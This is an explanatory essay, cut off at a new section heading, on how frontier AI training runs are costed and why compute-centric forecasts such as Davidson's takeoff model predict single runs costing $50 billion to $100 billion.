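# Compute, hardware and the case for $100 billion AI training runs

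## What a frontier training run is and what it costs today

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude acquire their abilities in training, a calculation that lasts weeks or months and fits a model to enormous amounts of data. Compute is the computation used to train or run such a system. Our World in Data, a publisher of research statistics, estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. According to the compute-centric view of AI progress, capability depends mainly on compute, so a forecaster who can predict spending, chip prices and the efficiency of algorithms can predict a good deal about AI. This view implies that single training runs will come to cost $50 billion to $100 billion or more.

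The largest training runs with public estimates cost far less than $100 billion: between $0.5 billion and $2 billion, depending on which expenses one counts. The companies behind them now spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute of all kinds. People use "the cost of training" for both kinds of figure, and for others in between.

### From random numbers to a finished model

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. In pretraining, software feeds the model text from websites, books and program code, cut into short pieces called tokens, and the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software compares this prediction with the actual next token, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that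 reduces the error. It repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

The unit for all this arithmetic is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Pretraining takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for the correction, which gives a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, which gives a total of 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP. This matches the figure in the database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts in the calculation. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while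 FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster. Press reports often mix up the two, so the unit is worth checking.

After pretraining, a model is good at continuing text but poor at doing what a user asks. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a bug in a program, and an automatic checker or a second model scores them. The software then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Much of this work is inference, which means running a model to produce output, as a chatbot does when it answers a customer's question. Chips spend more of their time waiting during inference than during pretraining, because the model produces tokens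 one at a time, whereas in pretraining it can process all the tokens of a passage at once.

Frontier training runs are far too large for one machine. The usual chip for comparison is the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, with a peak speed of 9.89×10¹⁴ FLOP/s on the 16-bit numbers common in training. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. At a realistic fraction of peak speed, that would take a single H100 about 46,000 years, or 100,000 of them five and a half months.

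Memory limits lead to the same conclusion. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1-405B takes up about 810 gigabytes before training starts, and an H100 holds 80. Developers spread one copy of the model over a group of chips and run many groups in parallel, each on different text. After every step, the groups must combine their corrections to the model before any can continue, so the chips need a very fast network, and a fault in one place can hold up the rest.

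This waiting lowers utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical peak that goes into training arithmetic. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with weaker links between chips. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. Even specialists are therefore unsure of utilisation by more than a factor of two for pretraining and at least a factor of four for reinforcement learning.

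### Four things that "the cost of training" can mean

If a developer rents its chips, the rental cost of a training run is the number of chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) multiplied by the hourly price, which covers the building, the electricity and the cloud provider's profit. Outsiders can estimate this cost more easily than any other because cloud companies publish their prices, but large customers negotiate their own terms and some developers own their hardware.

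For an owner the natural measure is the amortised cost: the share of the hardware's price that the run uses up, plus energy. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, worked out how to estimate it. Chips rarely wear out before they become obsolete, so the paper ties their loss of value to price-performance, the amount of computation that a dollar of hardware buys. Price-performance had been improving by 0.14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, which leaves a chip worth 72% of its starting value after twelve months. For the hardware part of a run this gives

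amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss. The value covers the chip together with its share of servers and networking. On this formula a run of three months uses up about 8% of the hardware's value. Energy is a separate sum: chip-hours times the power each chip draws, times an overhead for cooling and power distribution, times the price of electricity.

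The cluster cost is the full price of buying and housing the hardware, which somebody has to pay before the run can begin. Cottier and colleagues put the amortised cost of GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023, at $40 million, and the purchase price of the hardware that trained it at $800 million, excluding the building. After the run, the hardware goes on to train other models or serve customers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a current data centre that draws one gigawatt of power at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

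The last figure is the developer's yearly R&D compute bill. It covers all the computing a company does to create models: small experiments, generating synthetic training data, abandoned models, and the final training runs for the models it releases. It excludes inference for customers.

The first two GPT-4 figures differ by a factor of twenty, and both are correct. The difference matters a great deal at the scale the compute-centric view predicts. A $100 billion cluster is an extremely large construction project, but a run with an *amortised* cost of $100 billion would, at similar ratios, need hardware worth well over $1 trillion.

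### Turning FLOP into dollars

The rental cost follows from four numbers:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Renting the chips for a training run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4, would cost about $0.8 billion, assuming H100-class chips at 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so in an hour (3,600 seconds) it does 9.89×10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 3,600 ≈ 1.25×10¹⁸ useful FLOP. At that rate, the run takes about 400 million chip-hours.

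The rental cost also depends heavily on inputs other than compute. The table shows the cost of the same run under other assumptions. The three prices span the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu use.

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | At $1.50 an hour | At $2 an hour | At $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 936 million | $1.4 billion | $1.9 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 25% | 562 million | $0.8 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.7 billion |
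| 35% | 401 million | $0.6 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 50% | 281 million | $0.4 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.8 billion |

With compute held fixed, the cost varies almost sevenfold from one corner to the other. The mix of training methods can change the cost further. If half of the 5×10²⁶ FLOP went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and half to pretraining at 35%, the run would need about 900 million chip-hours and cost $1.8 billion at $2 an hour. Reinforcement learning has grown a great deal since GPT-4, so treating all training as pretraining when converting FLOP to dollars probably underestimates the cost of recent models.

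The estimated cost also depends on numerical precision and chip prices. Chips run faster on less precise numbers, so Denain and Wu assume a higher peak speed, 1.513×10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for the one model in their sample trained with 8-bit numbers. At equal utilisation, this cuts the cost by about a third. The hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 as demand outran supply, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At $2.60 an hour instead of $2, the worked example costs a little over $1 billion.

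Epoch AI independently estimates the amortised cost of Grok 4 at $500 million, in 2023 dollars. This is lower than the $0.8 billion result, as expected, because Cottier and colleagues found that rental prices gave costs about twice as high as the amortised method on average. Given the table above, such close agreement is partly luck, but it still makes it hard to believe that the largest runs of 2025 cost as little as $50 million or as much as $10 billion.

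### How fast the cost has grown

In 2024, when GPT-4 was still the most expensive training run publicly announced, Cottier and colleagues estimated the training costs of 41 models released from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. For each model, they looked up or estimated the type and number of chips and the training time, and combined these with 142 historical hardware prices, 52 for purchase and 90 for rental. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the costs and found that amortised cost had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. Rental cost and the purchase price of the hardware had each risen 2.5-fold a year.

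The agreement between the three methods gives some confidence in the growth rate. The trend is a less reliable guide to the cost of any single model, because costs vary widely around it. Time explains only 58% of the variation in the logarithm of amortised cost. Much of the scatter comes from Google's models, which are trained on TPUs, chips that Google designs itself and does not sell at a list price. The researchers had to estimate what TPUs cost to make. Excluding those models raises the growth rate to about 3-fold a year and improves the fit markedly, but leaves only 22 models.

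The paper also found that, on average, 44% of the amortised hardware and energy cost went to AI chips, 29% to the rest of the servers, 17% to the network that joins them and about a tenth to energy. For four models (GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra), it added the cost of experiments and staff. Hardware then made up 47% to 64% of development cost, staff (including their shares in the company) 29% to 49%, and energy only 2% to 6%. For GPT-4, staff cost nearly as much as hardware. The staff figures are the least certain, since they rest on the contributor lists of research papers and on websites where employees report their pay.

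Epoch AI now also publishes a faster rate on its dashboard, *Trends in AI*, which as updated in November 2026 has training costs growing 3.5-fold a year. Over four years, costs would grow 33-fold at the 2.4 rate and 150-fold at the 3.5 rate. Epoch AI does not explain on the dashboard how it measured the higher figure, so the reasons for the gap have to be inferred, but three seem likely.

The first is the choice of models. The dashboard's figure of 5-fold yearly growth in training compute covers the top five language models since 2020. Cottier and colleagues started in 2016 and included every kind of AI. Some of the early game-playing systems were very expensive for their day, which makes the trend line less steep. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017, had an amortised cost of about $600,000 in Epoch AI's table, 150 times that of GPT-2 two years later.

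TPUs are another candidate, because leaving them out of the 2024 sample already closes more than half of the gap.

Epoch AI may have derived the cost trend from other trends instead of adding up the costs of individual models. If utilisation stays the same, the yearly growth in cost is the growth in compute divided by the improvement in price-performance. The dashboard shows compute growing 5-fold a year and, since 2023, chip performance per dollar improving 1.49-fold a year. Dividing the first by the second gives cost growth of about 3.4-fold a year.

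A crude estimate from two models falls between the two rates. Amortised cost rose 250-fold from GPT-3 in May 2020 ($2 million) to Grok 4 in July 2025 ($500 million), or about 2.9-fold a year. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but 2.4-fold a year is probably too slow for the flagship language models discussed here.

### The final run is a small part of the bill

All these trends concern final training runs. Denain and Wu compared these runs with all the other computing that developers do to make models, and found that final runs are a fairly minor part of a company's budget.

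Denain and Wu started from an earlier Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. One company in one year could easily be a special case, so they also looked at MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their prospectuses disclosed R&D compute spending of $141 million for MiniMax in the year to September 2025 and $216 million for Z.ai in the year to June 2025. To estimate how much of that went to final runs, Denain and Wu took the training compute of the models each company released, allowed a one-quarter lag between spending and release, and converted FLOP into dollars with the rental formula above. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times, drawing different values for utilisation, price and any training compute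 the companies had not published, to measure how much the uncertainty in those inputs affected the result.

Final runs accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. All three estimates have wide error bars. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. This is roughly a lower bound, because the R&D total still includes Hailuo's development costs. Z.ai's true share could be lower than 12.3%, because its disclosed total covers fees to outside providers but omits hardware that it owns.

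The shares measure spending, and a dollar spent on experiments buys less computation than a dollar spent on final training, because experimental jobs fail, wait for one another and sit idle during debugging. Final runs would therefore take a larger share if measured in FLOP, though Denain and Wu do not estimate how much larger.

Cottier and colleagues had assumed that the total compute behind a model was 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run. The newer shares imply factors of about ten for OpenAI, eight for Z.ai and somewhat over four for MiniMax. Part of the difference is that the older factor was meant for the development of one model, while the newer ones cover all of a company's research, including projects that never led to a product. Part of it may be a real change in how developers work. In either case, when a company is said to spend billions on "training", most of the money probably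 goes to something other than the run that produced the model.

Frontier developers spend so much on experiments because they do not know in advance which ideas will work at scale. If that is the only reason, companies further back should be able to skip many experiments, by reading published work or training on the output of leading models, and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai does not. Denain and Wu rightly draw no conclusion from only three companies.

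### Runs and budgets in late 2026

The largest training run in Epoch AI's database is that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at an estimated 9.4×10²⁶ FLOP, as Our World in Data reported in December. That is nearly twice the compute used for Grok 4. With the same assumptions as before (H100-class chips, 35% utilisation, $2 per chip-hour), the rental formula gives a cost of about $1.5 billion. The true figure could well be lower, because newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar, or higher, because of reinforcement learning and this year's prices. Scaling up Grok 4's amortised cost in proportion to compute gives about $0.9 billion. This rough estimate is close to the amortised cost of about $1 billion by the start of 2027 that Cottier and colleagues projected in 2024 by extending their trend line.

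The largest training run in Epoch AI's database may not be the largest to date, because about half of the 1,102 notable models it tracks have no compute figure, and many of the gaps are among the newest leading models. The top seven entries by training compute all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic's absence from that list is weak evidence about the size of its runs.

Company-wide budgets are better documented, though some of the sources are more trustworthy than others. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. From this, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, meaning its chips matched the computing speed of 1.7 million H100s. The 90% interval is 1.25 to 2.2 million,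 and the estimate for a year earlier is about 390,000. The fleet is very large compared with any single run. At 35% utilisation, all of it together would have trained GPT-6 Astra in about eighteen days.

OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025, according to press reports. Greg Brockman, the company's president, testified under oath that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, as Epoch AI noted in May. Both figures include R&D and inference for customers, which each made up roughly half of the spending in 2025.

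The press figure of $16 billion for 2025 is consistent with the size of OpenAI's fleet. If the fleet grew at a steady rate over the year, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents and supplied about 7.9 billion chip-hours. That works out to about $2 per chip-hour, in the middle of the range that Denain and Wu assume.

The best evidence for Anthropic is the prospectus for its planned share sale, which puts spending on compute and infrastructure at $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Earlier press reports had given about $3 billion for the first quarter and $6 billion for the second, so the leaks were accurate. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts third-quarter spending at nearly $10 billion, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million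 in all of 2023. It puts OpenAI's growth at 3-fold a year.

Anthropic's compute spending has grown recently in part because it is paying higher prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the amended filing that the company attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to two items, the larger of which was $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts. Anthropic says such compute "currently costs significantly more" than what it buys under multi-year deals. Roughly half of the quarter's compute therefore came at a premium, and the rise in dollars overstates the rise in FLOP. The filing also lists about $895 billion in commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure, but these cover many years to come, so they don't belong in any of the four measures of what training costs now.

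We can only guess how much of these budgets goes into final runs, but older ratios give a rough estimate for OpenAI. If half of the $50 billion for 2026 goes to R&D, as in 2025, and a tenth of that half goes to final runs, as in 2024, then the company's final runs this year cost about $2.5 billion in total. Either ratio may have changed since, and the rise of reinforcement learning is a reason to think the share going to final runs has.

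## How the compute-centric framework works

A $100 billion training run would cost roughly a hundred times as much as today's largest. The most developed argument for expecting growth on that scale comes from two reports by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) built that estimate into a simulation in which AI, the chip industry and the wider economy affect one another.

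### The founding assumption

Davidson assumes that some amount of compute, possibly enormous, would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020. In the more careful version, experts in 2020 receive the compute, spend two to five years experimenting with it, and then design a training run that works. Algorithms discovered since 2020 only reduce the amount needed.

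Davidson defines human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), as AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. It could be one system or many narrow ones working together.

If the assumption holds, a forecaster needs to know only how much compute AGI requires and how fast the compute in the largest training run grows, and doesn't have to guess which ideas are still missing.

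Cotra took the first number from biology. One of the "anchors" is the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up and learns. Another is the computation evolution took to produce brains. Others are based on how much data it would take to train an artificial neural network that does about as much computation as a brain. The anchors gave a median of about 10³⁵ FLOP for transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, with a spread of many orders of magnitude on either side. Davidson raises this to 10³⁶ because AGI is a higher bar. By comparison, training GPT-6 Astra took a little under 10²⁷ FLOP.

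The second number comes from an identity:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Software here is a multiplier. If one FLOP with today's algorithms achieves as much as ten did with those of 2020, the multiplier is ten, and a run of 10²⁶ physical FLOP counts as 10²⁷ effective FLOP. Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add:

g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent)

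The growth rates add exactly only if they are instantaneous, as all of Davidson's are. An instantaneous rate of 40% means growth by a factor of e^0.4, or 1.49, in a year. In an example from Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report*, spending grows at 30% and the other two factors at 40% each. The total is 110%, so effective compute triples every year and takes about thirteen years to grow a millionfold.

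In this equation, an algorithm that is ten times better is worth as much as chips that are ten times cheaper or a budget that is ten times larger. In the short run, a developer can change only the budget. According to Davidson's slides for a talk, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, compute in the largest runs had grown by about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year over the previous decade, with 0.5 coming from higher spending and 0.1 from cheaper computation. Better algorithms added the equivalent of roughly 0.4 more. If these trends continue, training runs will become very expensive.

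### How Davidson projects each factor

Davidson assumes that governments and large companies will "wake up" to the economic value of advanced AI. In the simulation, this happens once AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them. Investment grows at its existing pace before the wake-up, and afterwards about as fast as factories and trained people allow. Davidson calls the resulting estimates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

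For hardware, he uses a standard model from growth economics in which new ideas get steadily harder to find. Each doubling of cumulative research spending doubles FLOP per dollar a fixed number of times. Between 2006 and 2022, the price-performance of graphics chips, which do most AI training, grew at 28% a year, while cumulative spending on semiconductor research grew at 5.4%. That is 5.2 doublings of price-performance for each doubling of spending. The figure for computer hardware from 1970 to 2008 was 7.1, so returns have been falling.

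Davidson expects yearly research spending to grow at 17% after the wake-up. For comparison, American defence research spending grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and Nvidia's research spending grew 19% a year from 2016 to 2021. Multiplying 17% by 5.2 gives 88%, which would double price-performance every nine months. But cumulative research spending already includes decades of past spending, so its growth takes about eight years to reach even 10%. For the first few years, FLOP per dollar keeps doubling about every three years.

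The framework estimates software progress the same way, but from much poorer data. OpenAI found that the compute needed for a fixed score in image recognition halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2020, while research effort in computer vision grew by perhaps 20% a year. This implies about 2.5 doublings of software for each doubling of research. Davidson halves this rate, following Cotra, who reasoned that researchers get quick feedback on an established benchmark and would make slower progress on something nobody has ever built. With research spending growing at 25% a year, software then improves at 31% a year, doubling every 2.2 years.

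Spending on the largest run is the world's total spending on compute multiplied by the share that one run takes. The share can rise quickly because it starts very low. Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated for Davidson that all the world's stand-alone graphics chips could perform about 2×10²⁸ FLOP in a year. Davidson takes a tenth of the world's yearly compute as the realistic maximum for one run, such as 30% of all chips for four months. The largest public run as of mid-2022 had used between 2 and 3×10²⁴ FLOP, so runs could grow by a factor of nearly a thousand before reaching that maximum. Davidson expected this factor to shrink to between 10 and 100 by 2030.

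The online summary is inconsistent about how fast the share would rise. It gives "~3X per year (growth rate of 72%)", but an instantaneous rate of 72% only slightly more than doubles a quantity in a year, and tripling it takes 110%. The longer report contains both versions. Davidson guesses at a factor of ten every two years in the discussion, which corresponds to the faster rate, but uses about 75% in the summing-up. The headline results appear to use the slower rate, since adding 75% for the share, 22% for total chip spending, 25% for hardware and 31% for software gives 153%, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, which is the initial speed Davidson reports. The "3X" may be a loose description of growth in total spending on the run, since 72% and 22% together make 2.6-fold growth. The share takes about three years to grow tenfold at the slower rate and about two at the faster one. This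 difference matters a good deal for the cost of training runs but has little effect on the date of AGI.

When the share reaches its ceiling, spending on one run can only grow as fast as total chip spending. Davidson estimates that growth at 22% a year, a doubling roughly every three years. He averaged three rough comparisons: the revenue growth of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, the growth of munitions output in the Second World War, and the time it takes to build a chip factory. The growth stops when the world spends 10% of its GDP on compute. With a tenth of that going to one run, a run can cost at most 1% of world GDP, or about $1 trillion. In Cotra's projection, rapid growth ended much earlier, at 1% of American GDP, or about $200 billion. A $100 billion run fits under either limit. Both limits apply to the cost of the compute the run uses, which is closer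 to the cost of renting a cluster than of buying one.

Davidson also treats dollars spent as a measure of the number of chips, and leaves out any rise in chip prices when demand exceeds supply. Prices have risen this year, so the same amount of compute could cost more than in the simulation.

### When AI does the research

The simulation is called the Full Takeoff Model. Epoch AI programmed it and put it on a public website where visitors can change the inputs, as Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains. At each time step, the program calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and looks up what share of tasks AI can perform at that level. AI then takes over those tasks in the economy, chip research and software research if there are enough chips to run it. Output grows, spending on compute rises, hardware and software improve faster, and the next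 run is bigger.

Suppose AI can do half of all tasks. People move to the other half, so each of those tasks has twice as many people and output doubles. If AI does its own half in unlimited quantity, output rises further, but only to about eight times the old level, because the tasks that still need people limit the total. In general, automating a fraction x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1−x) and at most 1/(1−x)³. The exponent of 3 reflects Davidson's guess at how badly one scarce task limits the others. At 20% automation the multiplier is between 1.25 and 2, and at 75% it is between 4 and 64. Davidson applies the same reasoning to research, and estimates that automation starts to matter for chips and software, relative to the growth in human research, when AI does about a quarter of cognitive tasks.

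He also gives a rough calculation of what happens once AI can do all of them. When he wrote, about 20,000 good researchers worked on AI software, and software efficiency doubled about every two years, so one doubling took 40,000 researcher-years. He supposes that by the time of AGI, a doubling will take a hundred times as much effort, or 4 million researcher-years. In his example, a developer trains AGI with 10³² effective FLOP over four months, then uses a tenth of the same computing power to run it. If matching one human takes 10¹⁶ effective FLOP/s, the developer could run about 100 million AI researchers, who would do 4 million researcher-years of work in less than a month.

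Whether software then keeps accelerating depends on how many times it doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. If 1,000 AI researchers take a year to double the cumulative total, the next doubling would take 2,000 researchers a year. If software has more than doubled in the meantime, the same chips can run more than 2,000 researchers, so the next doubling takes less than a year and later ones are shorter still. If it has less than doubled, each round takes longer than the last. Davidson's central estimate is 1.25 software doublings per doubling of research, only just above the threshold of 1, and he expects that number to fall. A shortage of compute for experiments could also slow the process.

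### The effective FLOP gap and the main results

Davidson mainly wanted to estimate the length of "takeoff", the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. This depends partly on the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train the second kind of AI than the first. His best guesses for the training requirements are 10³² effective FLOP for 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ for all of them, a gap of four orders of magnitude, though he considers anything from one to eight plausible.

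The evidence for a gap of four orders of magnitude is weak. GPT-3 took about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and Davidson, who has used both, guesses that two more jumps of similar size would cover the gap, which suggests five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of human brains suggest a smaller gap. A brain that is 10% larger goes with about five more IQ points, and if that relationship held over a tenfold increase (Davidson calls this extrapolating "heroically"), one or two orders of magnitude would be enough.

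At an average of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, crossing the gap takes eight years. The full simulation adds more bottlenecks, which lengthen the time to about twelve years, and automation, which then shortens it to about five. Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he thought plausible. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of outcomes ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median date for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than in Cotra's model with the same distribution of training requirements. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on the project's website, gives medians of 2045 and 3.6 years, evidently from a different version.

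Counterintuitively, a wider gap brings AGI forward if the requirement for AGI is held fixed, because AI that can do 20% of tasks then arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research.

### What $100 billion would buy in 2030

With H100-class chips at 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a dollar buys about 6×10¹⁷ FLOP. If price-performance keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, the rate on Epoch AI's dashboard, a dollar will buy 4.9 times as much in 2030, or about 3×10¹⁸ FLOP. A training run that spent $100 billion on renting chips would then get 3×10²⁹ FLOP, about 300 times the compute of GPT-6 Astra. A cluster that costs $100 billion would deliver perhaps a sixth as much in a three-month run.

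To convert this to effective compute, we multiply it by the improvement in software since 2020. The table shows the results for four rates of improvement: the cautious rate Cotra and Davidson used for past progress, the rate OpenAI measured in image recognition, the rate in Davidson's slides, and a threefold yearly improvement, which is in line with more recent estimates for language models.

| Software progress since 2020 | Multiplier by 2030 | Effective FLOP for $100 billion | Compared with 10³² (20% of tasks) | Compared with 10³⁶ (all tasks) |
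|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 16 | 5×10³⁰ | 21 times too small | 210,000 times too small |
| Doubling every 16 months | 180 | 5×10³¹ | about half | 19,000 times too small |
| 2.5-fold a year | 10,000 | 3×10³³ | 30 times larger | 340 times too small |
| 3-fold a year | 59,000 | 2×10³⁴ | 175 times larger | 57 times too small |

The same money buys about 3,700 times as much in the last row as in the first. The other inputs to the calculation matter far less. Plausible differences in utilisation and hourly price together change the result by less than a factor of seven, and an end to improvements in price-performance would make it a fifth as large.

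With the slowest software progress, reaching 10³² in 2030 would cost about $2 trillion, twice Davidson's ceiling for a single run. With the fastest, it would cost about $0.6 billion, less than it costs to rent the hardware for the largest runs today. The cost would be $100 billion only if software improved about 1.8-fold a year. The identity therefore implies a $100 billion run only when combined with particular assumptions about algorithmic progress and the target developers choose.

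The training requirement is even less certain than the rate of software progress. Because some people considered his median requirement for all cognitive tasks too high, Davidson repeated the simulation with a median of about 10³¹ FLOP, five orders of magnitude lower. This moved the median date for full automation from 2043 to 2033. A $100 billion run in 2030 would reach about half of this lower requirement even with the slowest software progress, and 300 times the requirement if software improves 2.5-fold a year.

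A model can also make up for a smaller training run by using more compute when it answers. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best one improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson thinks this trade could lower the training requirement for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, to between 10³³ and 10³⁵. The last row of the table is in the middle of that range.

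Today's models offer a crude check on the thresholds. GPT-6 Astra comes to about 5×10²⁷ effective FLOP assuming the slowest software progress and 7×10²⁹ assuming the fastest, both well below 10³². If current models could already take over a fifth of cognitive work, given a year of adjustment, then Davidson's thresholds are too high.

### Objections and replies

Much of the criticism concerns the requirement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected Cotra's whole method because he thinks brains and computer programs use computation too differently for us to learn much about one from the other. *Biological Anchors* reviews this dispute. A reviewer of Davidson's report, whose comments appear in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, also distrusts comparisons with the brain and would not be surprised if artificial networks could match it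 with 1% of its connections, which would have put AGI within a factor of ten of the models of the time.

The reviewer argues that the FLOP gap is the distance between the easiest and the hardest economically useful tasks for AI, so evidence from within one field, such as how much compute separates an amateur from a champion at Go, is barely relevant. Comparisons of brain size give only a lower limit, and averaging several lower limits does not produce a best estimate. This reasoning seems right to me, and it suggests a gap wider than four orders of magnitude.

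Davidson responds to doubts about the inputs by varying them. He finds that the training requirement affects takeoff speed the most, followed by the FLOP gap, and anyone who disagrees with his numbers can enter their own on the website. This is a fair answer to people who dispute the model's numbers, but it doesn't address objections to its structure.

In the identity, better software multiplies the value of every FLOP by the same amount, however large the run. Measurements that Droppo and Elibol published in 2021 suggest that the multiplier can instead grow with the size of the run. They compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The two were equally efficient at about 3.5×10¹⁸ FLOP, and above that point the transformer's lead grew with scale. By the reviewer's calculation, a multiplier measured at 10²⁴ FLOP would be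 about 150 times too small at 10³⁶, and three such advances would make it wrong by a factor of several million. The figure of 150 extrapolates from one comparison across twelve orders of magnitude, so I would not put much weight on it. But if the effect is real, an algorithm has no single multiplier, and measurements on small models understate how much large runs gain from better algorithms.

Davidson acknowledges that the model leaves out data. Developers also need text, problems and simulated environments to train on, and the supply of good data does not double every one to three years the way compute has. Takeoff will be slower than in the simulation if good data is slow to produce, and could be faster if developers can produce it quickly. Davidson suggests that a fuller model would measure a combined gap in compute and data, which developers could cross with more of either. Nobody has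 quantified this in his framework.

New paradigms are a harder problem for the framework, because Davidson considers only AGI that developers reach by improving and scaling up existing kinds of machine learning. The reviewer thought that a new trick might carry AI "rapidly over the finish line" within a few years, and gave the example of chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Davidson finds the specific arguments for sudden jumps unconvincing, but gives about a 6% chance of a jump near human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress. One can always enter a discovery into the equation afterwards as a large gain in software, but the equation doesn't help predict it.

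The simulation also assumes no delay between developing an AI system and using it, although companies take years to reorganise work around a new technology. Davidson answers that his milestones concern what AI could readily automate, whether or not anyone has done so. He expects short delays where the feedback is strongest, in AI research and chip production, since neither deals directly with the public. The reviewer objects that runaway growth requires the delay between a discovery and its use to shrink towards zero, and that Davidson should argue for this explicitly. Davidson partly concedes the point. His own forecast makes takeoff about 30% longer than the simulation does, to allow for delays and other practical difficulties.

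The reviewer also suggested starting the model in 2012 to see how well it would have predicted the following decade. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, John Crox ran a different test in 2025. He compared Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts with Epoch AI's data for the years since 2020 and with companies' latest plans, and found that both had underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute. This is evidence that their growth rates were too cautious, but it doesn't test their thresholds for how much effective compute AGI requires.

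The framework's weakest part for estimating the cost of training runs is its treatment of investors. Davidson assumes that spending grows at one rate before the wake-up and at another after it, rather than modelling investors' incentives. He calls these assumptions "hacky". Greenblatt, who reviewed GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, thinks it treats investors better. In GATE, AI earns money by automating work, and investors put that money into more chip factories.

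## How forecasts reach $50 billion to $100 billion for one run

Davidson's simulation allows for a $100 billion training run, but most people who have forecast a single run of that size used simpler methods. Some extended the past growth of training costs. Others multiplied the cost of one generation of models to estimate the next, asked whether each success would justify a bigger investment, or priced the clusters that companies planned to build. The resulting figures are similar, but they measure different things.

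### Extending the trend line

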